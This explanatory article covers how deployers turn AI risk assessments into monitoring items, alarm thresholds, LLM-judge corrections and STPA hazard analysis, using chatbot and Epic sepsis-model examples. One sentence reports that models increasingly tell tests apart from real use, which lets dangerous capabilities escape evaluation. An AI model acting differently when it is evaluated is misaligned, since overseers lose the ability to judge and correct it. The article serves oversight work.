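# From risk assessment to production monitoring for deployed AI systems

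## What risk assessments and production monitoring are

A risk assessment for an AI system is a written judgment of what harm the system could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and what the responsible organisation does about it. It is usually written before launch and may be revised during use. Many governments ask for a version focused on the effects on people and their rights, which they call an impact assessment. Production monitoring is the checking done after launch, when the system handles real users and real data ("production" is the software industry's term for live use). In principle, the two fit together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after launch as comparing real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and searching for new risks. For that comparison to work, the earlier analysis must be specific enough that real-world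 outcomes could show it to be wrong.

### The basic terms, in an online shop

An online shop might pay a software company for a website chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds. The software company is the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. Within the shop, the operator is the person or team that runs the chatbot day to day, probably someone in customer service. The reviewer checks the risk assessment and approves or refuses the chatbot's use. In a small firm, one person may be both operator and reviewer, which makes the check weaker.

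One entry in the shop's assessment might be that the chatbot could promise a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. *Manage*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so the entry needs an estimate of both. If the shop expects one wrong promise in every 500 conversations, at an average cost of £40, then 2,000 conversations a day would lead to four wrong promises and a cost of £160 a day.

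A control is a measure that prevents or reduces a harm, such as a filter, a human check or a limit on use. The shop could require an employee to confirm every refund promise before the customer sees it. If the employee catches three of the four wrong promises made each day, one still gets through. That remainder is the residual risk, which the reviewer accepts or refuses. NIST advises organisations to write down residual risks and disclose them to anyone who later acquires the system.

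All of these figures depend on assumptions, which are statements that could stop being true after launch. The shop assumes that the employee has time to read each request, that the refund policy will stay the same, and that the provider will not replace the underlying model with one that behaves differently. A monitoring item is one thing the shop checks while the chatbot is running, to detect such a change. Each item has an indicator to watch, an alarm threshold, a checking frequency, an owner and an agreed response.

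### Why testing before launch cannot settle the matter

Thorough testing without later monitoring can leave rare failures undetected. Suppose the shop tests the chatbot on 1,000 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no wrong promises. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or six wrong promises a day at the shop's volume. A test ten times larger would lower that limit to 0.03%.

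Even this is a favorable reading of the test, because it assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones and that nothing changes afterwards. AI systems can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a correct answer from the chatbot one day is weak evidence that it will answer correctly the next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this variability as one reason for measuring after launch.

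Real users are harder to anticipate than variation in a model's outputs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from February 2026, examined people who used language models to assess medical cases. The models did well on the cases by themselves, but people working with a model judged urgency no better than the control group and were worse than it at identifying the relevant conditions. Some users left out information that the model needed. The models typically offered a little over two possible answers per conversation, and users chose badly among them. Two common ways of testing medical ability missed the problem because they measured the model's medical knowledge and left out the conversation. A refund chatbot may have less trouble with this, since medicine is a demanding setting, but its customers will also describe their orders incompletely.

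After launch, an AI system may also stop behaving as it did in development. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes several ways this can happen: the incoming data shift, a system that supplies the data breaks, or the patterns that the model learned stop holding. A gradual shift in performance is commonly called drift. These failures can occur without any error message. A chatbot, for example, may keep giving fluent answers that describe last season's refund policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, the environment can change unpredictably even within a single session.

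Pre-deployment tests have become less reliable for the most capable general-purpose models. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities. Defenses against deliberate attack are also limited in principle. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI and proved that no set of guardrails is robust against adversarial prompts. NIST (2026) presents this result as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

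The case against relying on tests alone is stronger than the case that monitoring catches what they miss. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and most of those are practitioner material such as vendors' websites. Another 24 report evaluations offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. An organisation that buys a monitoring tool today is therefore mostly relying on the seller's claims about how well it works.

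### What practitioners told NIST

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues as AI 800-4 in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced the report after holding three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. NIST counts about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten agencies. The attendance figures add up to 216, but the report's appendix gives a total of over 250. The team also collected 87 papers, starting from 23 and following their citations, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops by theme.

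This method catalogues informed people's concerns but cannot show how many organisations have a given problem. The workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The paper focuses on generative AI but describes its concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

The report divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the shop.

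| Category | Question behind it | Example for the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of refund answers that match the current policy |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Share of customers who ask for a human after an answer |
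| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's order details |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Deletion of chat logs by the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether customers with weak language skills lose valid refunds more often |

The categories overlap, as the authors acknowledge, so one incident can fall under several. Workshop attendees devoted a larger share of their remarks to human factors than the papers did, and the authors suggest that this area may be underexplored. The last category is the hardest for a single deployer to monitor, because a shop sees its own customers but little of what happens across an economy where many businesses use similar chatbots.

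Operators cannot tell from a list of categories what to count. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is partly because useful measures depend on how a system is used, and a hospital has no use for a count of wrong refund promises. Attendees also asked where performance baselines come from, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. In the shop, that would mean watching response times because the software already records them, and never counting wrong promises. A risk assessment is an obvious remedy because it already lists the harms that matter, but it may not describe them in a form that anyone can count.

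Monitoring also requires a plan for responding to what it detects. One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". This gap remained in November 2026, when NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. (The bulletin uses SI, for "super intelligence", where earlier NIST documents use AI.) The remaining work included updating NIST's incident response guidelines and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users.

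Deployers often cannot see into the systems they depend on. An attendee told Rao and colleagues, about applications from outside suppliers, that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". A developer, in turn, does not learn how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it. Contracts and privacy law can block this exchange of information even when both sides want it. These gaps constrain the shop's assessment. If the reviewer's approval assumes a stable model and the provider does not announce updates, the shop has to detect changes from the chatbot's answers or negotiate for notice.

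Another complaint was administrative burden, though the evidence for it is thinner. In the report's example, an attendee called compliance "incredibly burdensome" and described months-long waits for approval of field studies, even those exempt from the full rules on human subjects. This complaint is about research approvals, so it makes it plausible, but does not show, that long assessment forms also discourage the work they are meant to support. Attendees also raised the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff, both of which would make a long list of checks harder to sustain.

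The workshops reached no consensus on who should monitor. Attendees asked who is responsible for fixing an incident, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The person who notices a problem may well lack the authority to switch the system off. In the shop, the operator might see the wrong promises first, while only the provider can change the model. NIST advises organisations to document who will maintain, monitor and update a system after deployment, which at least identifies who is responsible but does not give them the power to act.

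It was equally unclear how often to check. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and others wondered whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to particular events. Naveed and colleagues offer a partial answer, that the right frequency depends on how quickly the evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what checking costs and how much human judgment it takes. If customers complain about a refused refund three weeks after the conversation, checking complaints hourly will not reveal the error much sooner, but checking a daily sample of conversations might. An event that calls for revisiting the risk assessment, such as a new model version or a new group of users, is a reassessment trigger. Rao and colleagues found no agreement in the literature they reviewed on which events should qualify.

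One attendee asked how the risk assessment for each use case affects monitoring after deployment, and the report leaves that open too. In practice, an operator and a reviewer need to know how the entries in an assessment become things that someone checks while the system runs, which questions the assessment must contain to make that possible, and how short the form can be while still giving the reviewer enough to decide on.

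## A worked example: turning a chatbot's risk assessment into a monitoring list

The benefits agency in this example and its figures are invented. The agency runs a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim and handles 20,000 conversations a week. The agency is the deployer and rents the underlying language model from an outside provider. One line of its risk assessment reads "wrong eligibility advice stops someone from applying". This is a reasonable concern, but staff couldn't check for it in practice because the line doesn't specify what counts as wrong advice, how much of it the agency expects, or who would act if there were more than expected.

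### From one line to one monitoring item

The agency can fill those gaps in ten steps, which produce this entry:

| Step | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | A person entitled to a benefit never claims it and loses the money |
| Cause | The chatbot tells an eligible person, or lets them conclude, that they do not qualify |
| Control | Every eligibility answer ends with a link to the application form and an offer of a call from a caseworker |
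| Assumption | Wrong advice occurs in about 1% of conversations, as it did in testing |
| Indicator | Number of conversations with wrong advice among 300 drawn at random |
| Alarm threshold | 7 or more |
| Frequency | Weekly |
| Owner | The head of the enquiries team, by name |
| Response | Within one working day, reread the errors; if they share a cause, switch off eligibility answers for the benefits affected |
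| Reassessment trigger | A new model version, a new benefit or a new language |

The indicator is awkward to choose because the agency cannot see the harm when a person gives up and never applies. Instead, it counts instances of the chatbot's advice that could cause the harm, which people can identify by reading transcripts. The count is a slightly inaccurate measure of harm, since some users will ignore the advice and apply anyway.

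Graders also need to define an error, which here means advice that would wrongly discourage an eligible person. The testers must have used the same definition before launch, or their 1% can't serve as a baseline. Errors are harder to judge when a user never mentions her disabled child, because the chatbot's answer may be right for the facts it had but wrong for her. The medical study described earlier found users leaving out information in much the same way. One workable rule is to count an error whenever the chatbot failed to ask for a fact that the eligibility rules depend on.

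The owner must have the authority to carry out the response, which can have several levels. NTIA's *Appendix*, a monitoring template from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, has a grid that matches combinations of indicator values with possible responses, including doing nothing. Its weapons scenario is only an illustration, but a benefits agency could use the same structure. At 7 errors, the head of enquiries rereads the conversations, and at 10 she switches off eligibility answers before rereading them. If the error rate were still 1%, a count of 10 or more would occur by chance about once in 17 years.

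### Where to set the alarm

At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 conversations contains three errors on average, but the count varies from week to week. The Poisson distribution approximates this variation well. If the expected number of errors is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. With λ = 3, the chances of 0 to 6 errors add up to 96.6%, so a count of 7 or more occurs in about 3% of weeks even when the error rate hasn't changed. If the true rate rises to 3%, then λ = 9, and the count reaches 7 or more in about 79% of weeks.

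Moving the threshold by one changes both figures a good deal:

| Alarm at | False alarms (rate still 1%) | Weeks in which a rise to 2% sets off the alarm | Weeks in which a rise to 3% sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | 8% | 55% | 88% |
| 7 errors | 3% | 39% | 79% |
| 8 errors | 1% | 26% | 68% |

A threshold of 7 produces slightly fewer than two false alarms a year. It catches a tripling of the error rate within two weeks about 96% of the time. It misses a doubling in most single weeks, but catches it within four weeks about 86% of the time. If the rate doubles to 2%, 400 people a week get wrong advice, instead of the 200 the assessment expected. The reviewer can use these figures to decide whether the threshold is acceptable.

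All of this depends on the baseline error rate of 1%, which is only an estimate. If the testers found 10 errors in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it had been 1.5% from the start, the alarm would go off in 17% of weeks, or about nine times a year, and the owner would soon stop taking it seriously. The agency should therefore use the first month or two of live grading to check the baseline. Any change to the baseline needs the reviewer's agreement, because otherwise the agency can redefine whatever the chatbot does as normal.

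False alarms also limit how many items the list can hold. With twenty independent items of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is about 50% (1 − 0.966^20), compared with 13% for four items. Someone has to look into every alarm, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, count that triage as a significant overhead of automated detection.

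If a grader takes six minutes to read a conversation and check it against the rules, grading 300 conversations a week takes 30 hours, which is most of one person's job. Twenty items with separate samples would take 600 hours a week, or 16 full-time staff. Sharing a sample between items saves a lot of time when a grader can check the same conversation for several kinds of error. Sharing works less well for a harm confined to a rare kind of conversation, such as those about a bereavement benefit, because a random 300 may include only two or three.

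Some harms in the assessment will not have appeared in the week's 300 graded conversations. For example, the chatbot might tell someone to withdraw a claim that is already in progress. As with the shop's clean test, even if none of the 300 conversations contains this error, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1% (the "rule of three", at 95% confidence). With 20,000 conversations a week, that would be 200 people a week, so one clean week is weak reassurance. A clean year, with 15,600 graded conversations, lowers the limit to about 0.02%, or four people a week, provided the rate held steady all year.

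*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to estimate rare failures than waiting for them. The method generates many partial answers from a model and keeps shifting effort towards the ones that look likely to end in the failure. In the paper's safety-related experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. However, the method identifies those answers from the model's internal states, which an agency that rents its model usually can't access. The agency could ask the provider to run the test.

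### Three more items, from a control, an assumption and a supplier

The other items on the agency's list need less arithmetic.

| Line in the assessment | Indicator and alarm threshold | Frequency | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: a caseworker calls back within two working days | More than 5% of callbacks late | Weekly, all callbacks | Caseworker manager | Move staff to callbacks, or take the chatbot off the complicated benefits |
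| Assumption: the chatbot's reference text matches the rules in force | Any rule that has changed in law but not in the text | On the day of each rule change, and monthly | Policy editor | Block answers on that benefit until the text is right |
| Supplier dependency: the provider does not change the model unannounced | A new version number, or more changed verdicts than usual on 200 fixed questions | Nightly | Technical lead | Repeat the pre-launch test and reopen the assessment |

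The callback item has no sampling error, because the phone system records every call. It also gives warning before any harm occurs. The callbacks exist to catch people whom the chatbot has misled, so if they are running a week late, the residual risk is higher than the reviewer accepted.

If users start asking about different things, the weekly error count may change, but the answers to the 200 fixed questions should not. A shift in those answers points to a change in the model, its instructions or its reference text. The answers will vary a little from night to night anyway, so the agency should run the set for a couple of weeks before launch to learn how much variation is usual. It should also record the model version with every conversation so that it can later tell which model gave which answers.

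These items cover only some of the ways a deployed chatbot can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible changes in the users' prompts, the model, the document retrieval system, the software tools the chatbot calls, the user feedback loop and the policy on what to refuse. An agency does not need an item for each, because the weekly grading would detect a large enough change in any of them. The other three items mostly help to explain a change or detect it sooner.

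### Finding what to monitor with hazard analysis

All four items came from risks that someone at the agency had already thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, helps find risks that nobody has listed yet. It treats safety as depending on how the people and machines in a system control one another, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

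*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the steps. Analysts first name the losses, meaning violations of something the people involved value, and the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They use the diagram to list unsafe control actions, then work out the scenarios that could cause them.

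For the agency, the loss is an eligible person going without money, and the hazard is that an eligible person believes they do not qualify. The control actions include giving an eligibility verdict and offering a caseworker. STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and each has a version here:

- Nobody takes the action when it is needed: the chatbot does not offer a caseworker to someone with unusual circumstances.
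- The action itself does harm: the chatbot tells an eligible person that they do not qualify.
- The action comes too early, too late or out of order: the chatbot gives a verdict before asking who lives in the household.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the session times out before the person gets the link to the form.

The agency's original line covered only the wrong verdict. The verdict given too early is arguably the more useful finding because it gives a simple condition, "no verdict before the household questions", which a program can check in all 20,000 conversations without human grading. Analysts commonly get such conditions by writing a rule that forbids the hazard, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for the most capable AI models.

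*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) follows this chain all the way to working monitors for a car's automatic emergency braking. One loss was death or injury in a collision, and one hazard was an unsafe distance to the object ahead. In one unsafe control action, the braking controller brakes but sends the speed controller a wrong status signal, so the speed controller keeps accelerating. The monitor condition derived from this scenario is that the braking status must not be zero whenever deceleration exceeds a set limit.

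They then simulated the car and injected that fault. After four seconds, the gap to the object ahead had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor on the braking controller detected the fault well before that point. Monitors on the speed controller and the car's internal network did not raise an alert, because both were working correctly. In another test, the researchers delayed messages on the network. The network monitor detected this first, and the braking monitor detected it later, once the effects had spread. This is a reason for the agency to check the reference text directly as well as the final answers, since a check near the source of a fault can give more warning.

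The test is limited, though, because the researchers injected only faults that their analysis had already described. The result shows that monitors built this way catch expected faults early, but not how many hazards the analysis missed. Braking also suits the method unusually well, because distance and deceleration are numbers with clear limits. An earlier project on insulin delivery, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), had the same advantage. A chatbot's "wrong advice" has no such numeric limit, so someone still has to read it.

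Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature infants, one that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They concluded that the basic steps carry over to AI with some adaptation, and they list ongoing monitoring among the method's benefits. But people disagree about what counts as harm from AI far more than they do about a plane crash. The work was also slow. The insulin case took monthly meetings for eight months, and the image case took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. A benefits agency could spend a few afternoons on it, which should be enough to go through the four kinds of unsafe action for its main control actions.

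More recent work applies STPA to AI agents and to AI tools for safety analysis. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a project in which Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive rules about which tools an agent may use, in what order, and where data may flow, and then enforced those rules while the agent ran. The paper objects that this approach requires someone to list the hazards at design time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to tools that use a language model to help with safety analysis. It found hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and two documents coming from different model versions without anyone noticing. The agency could address both with the version record described above.

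### Lines that should stay off the list

Many lines in a risk assessment do not belong in weekly monitoring. Some are settled once, before launch, such as whether the agency has the legal power to process health information through a chatbot and whether the contract gives it the right to read transcripts. These answers need a date and a signature, and a reassessment trigger can reopen them if the contract or the purpose changes.

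Other lines describe something the agency can measure but would not act on, such as the average length of conversations. Before adding an item like this, the reviewer can ask its owner what they would do if it triggered an alarm. If they would only mention it at a meeting, the figure can go into a quarterly report instead.

The difficult lines in the risk assessment are those about serious harm that nobody can observe. The agency's weekly count measures wrong advice but does not include the people who believed it and never applied. It is correct to leave such lines off the monitoring list because they have no indicator, but the risk still has to be addressed in some other way.

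The strongest answer is to restrict the chatbot's use so that the harm becomes less likely. The agency could forbid the chatbot from telling anyone that they do not qualify. The chatbot could still say "you may qualify" and explain how to apply, but only a caseworker could say no. The agency would receive more applications from people who do not qualify, but the rule would be easy to monitor because a program can search every conversation for a forbidden verdict.

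An audit can measure part of what remains. Twice a year, staff could phone 200 people who asked about a benefit and, with their consent, go through the rules to find out how many were eligible but had never applied. The result would be rough, because people who agree to the call may differ from those who refuse, but it would be the only direct evidence of the harm.

Complaints are the third source. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. They add that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, come to light only when those affected report them. Complaints may not help much here, because someone who wrongly believes they do not qualify has no reason to complain. The agency should therefore also ask welfare charities, whose advisers meet such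 people later. If the restriction, the audit and the complaints together still leave an unacceptable risk, the reviewer should refuse the use.

### Monitoring with fewer human labels

Grading takes thirty hours a week, and another language model could do it instead. Researchers call such a model an "LLM judge", and they call the human verdicts they compare with its verdicts "labels". The judge could read all 20,000 conversations, but it also makes mistakes. When the chatbot's errors are rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

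Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong advice and wrongly flags 5% of correct advice. At a true error rate of 1%, it flags 5.85% of conversations, or 1,170 a week, of which only 180 are real errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical correction from medical screening. In terms of flags, it is:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

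Here that gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is the correct 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) runs the calculation in reverse to turn a limit on errors into a limit on flags. To raise an alarm at a true error rate of 3%, the alarm is set to go off when the judge flags 7.55% of conversations.

But the agency has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. If the false-flag rate is really 6% and the agency believes it is 5%, the corrected error rate comes out at 2.2% when nothing has changed. A sample of 300 correct answers estimates the false-flag rate only to within about 2.5 percentage points. So the agency would have used its 300 labels to study the judge and would know less about the chatbot than if people had graded 300 random conversations.

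Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for this comparison. By that formula, using the agency's judge takes nearly seven times as many human labels as random grading to reach the same precision. At a 1% error rate, a judge that catches 90% of errors would save labels only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.75% of correct answers. In their experiments, eight models judged one another. Only 6 of the 56 pairs saved human labels on a text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark that includes images. These were multiple-choice tests with simulated audits, and the analysis assumes representative samples and a judge whose behaviour stays the same.

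Lee and colleagues reached a similar result. None of the seven judges they tested beat human-only grading on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although one judge did on an easier benchmark. Stronger judges came closer, so newer models may beat human-only grading. But the advantage of using a judge is greatest when about half the answers are wrong, far above the 1% error rate an agency might be watching for. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gets more information from a small sample of human grades by assuming limits on the judge's error rates, which helps if those limits are correct.

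These corrections depend on the judge making mistakes at the same rates on live conversations as on the labelled ones. The agency can avoid relying on that by having people label a few fresh, randomly chosen conversations in every round. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses such labels. It averages the judge's verdicts over many unlabelled cases, then adds a correction from the cases that both the judge and a person have graded. An alarm goes off when a cautious low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate by more than an agreed tolerance.

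Their guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring runs. It requires random sampling and some human labels in every round, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the judge. The agency's weekly threshold has no such long-run limit. A 3% chance of a false alarm each week adds up to an 83% chance of at least one over a year.

A good judge mainly makes the alarm faster, and the gain was small in the language-model test. After harder questions were introduced, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 using human labels alone. The method also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late rise in errors. If the agency's chatbot ran at 1% for 50 weeks and then jumped to 3%, the average would take another 50 weeks to reach 2%. An agency using this method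 would want to restart the average regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

Another approach keeps the human graders but selects more carefully which answers they read. Choi and colleagues group answers by the model's stated confidence, then sample at random within each group. The estimate of accuracy stays valid even when the stated confidence is badly off, because the method doesn't assume that confidence is accurate. With 200 labels on a model that was right 80.5% of the time, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Plain random sampling would give about 2.8, so the gain is modest. Taking equal numbers from every group was much worse, at 4.6.

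The gain can be far larger when errors are rare and something predicts where they are. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also sample suspicious cases more often within each group, then give errors found among those cases less weight to compensate. On a classifier of handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.99%, almost exactly the agency's, 100 labels chosen this way were about nine times as efficient as 100 chosen at random. On an image classifier that was wrong 19% of the time, the ratio was only about 1.6. Every case must keep some chance of selection, and the advantage can disappear when the suspicion scores point to the wrong cases. Chatbot conversations may well be harder to score than digits. The agency could use its judge's flags as the suspicion score, which is a safer use of an unreliable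 judge. It would then need a new alarm threshold, because 7 errors in a sample weighted towards suspicious conversations don't imply the same error rate as 7 in a random sample.

The judge is also a supplier dependency, because its provider can change it without notice. If the flag rate then moved, the agency could not tell whether the chatbot or the judge was responsible. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, so a change in those scores can only come from the judge. This method identified a real version change in all 60 runs and a change to stricter grading instructions in 110 of 120. It works only if the judge rescores the items often enough to expose the change before the main alarm misleads anyone. Li also found that the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test each time new data arrive raised false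 alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Going without human labels is riskier. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), two automatic quality metrics rose while accuracy fell after models switched from fresh prompts to prompts that included earlier dialogue. None of the drift tests in that study passed. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a model that estimates a system's risk continuously from its behaviour, without a true label at each step. They prove guarantees under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, but someone must still specify what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. The benefits agency already had to answer both questions in its risk assessment.

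## A hospital sepsis alert that performed worse than expected

Unlike the benefits agency, which took its 1% baseline from its own tests, many US hospitals relied on the supplier's figures for their sepsis alert. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is a leading cause of death in hospital, so early treatment matters. In 2018 Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of its electronic health record, one of the most widely used in the US. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time a large outside test appeared in 2021.

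### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of those hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

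AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. At 0.63, the model puts such a pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flags at a given threshold. The researchers set the threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, and found a sensitivity of 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the cases. It still raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, then, about 70 patients had sepsis and 180 set off an alert, but only about 22 were in both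 groups.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch and had picked a low threshold that suits a rapid response team better than ward doctors and nurses. It also calculated that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

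A higher threshold would have cut the false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it is calculated across all thresholds. The 183 patients were about 7% of the sepsis cases. Alerts went off in roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, or 38 for each of those patients. A dedicated team might accept that ratio, but a ward nurse with other work to do probably would not.

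Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure came from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan researchers used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, whereas Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes is imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor who already suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises and the model looks accurate, but the doctor learns nothing from the alert.

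### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still running the original. Several more outside studies had tested the original by then, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested it at two county emergency departments. Across outside validations, the original's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

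Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The original ran silently for comparison. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table shows the new version's results when each site sets the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

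| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the alert was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

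A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. The AUC also doesn't show where the alert is most useful. Michigan had the lowest AUC, but its alerts came furthest ahead of its clinicians, perhaps because sepsis tended to develop later there. The last row reflects Epic's own statement that the score is unreliable in the first hour for anyone without a blood count result. The study left those patients out, so the 60% overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model would catch.

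Even with the better model, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis over a 12-hour horizon. Measured performance also depends heavily on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted patients, with 6 false alerts for every true one, but 0.62 when they scored the predictions hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

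The per-patient figure overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, the calculation takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alert. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted under five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The hourly figure is also imperfect because it depends on the chosen time windows, but it more closely describes the work of a nurse who has to answer each alert.

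Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce this load. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. At Tufts, simulated muting lowered the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been right. This control can therefore create a new risk, so a hospital that relies on it should count the sepsis cases that begin while a patient's alerts are muted.

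### What a local risk assessment would have recorded

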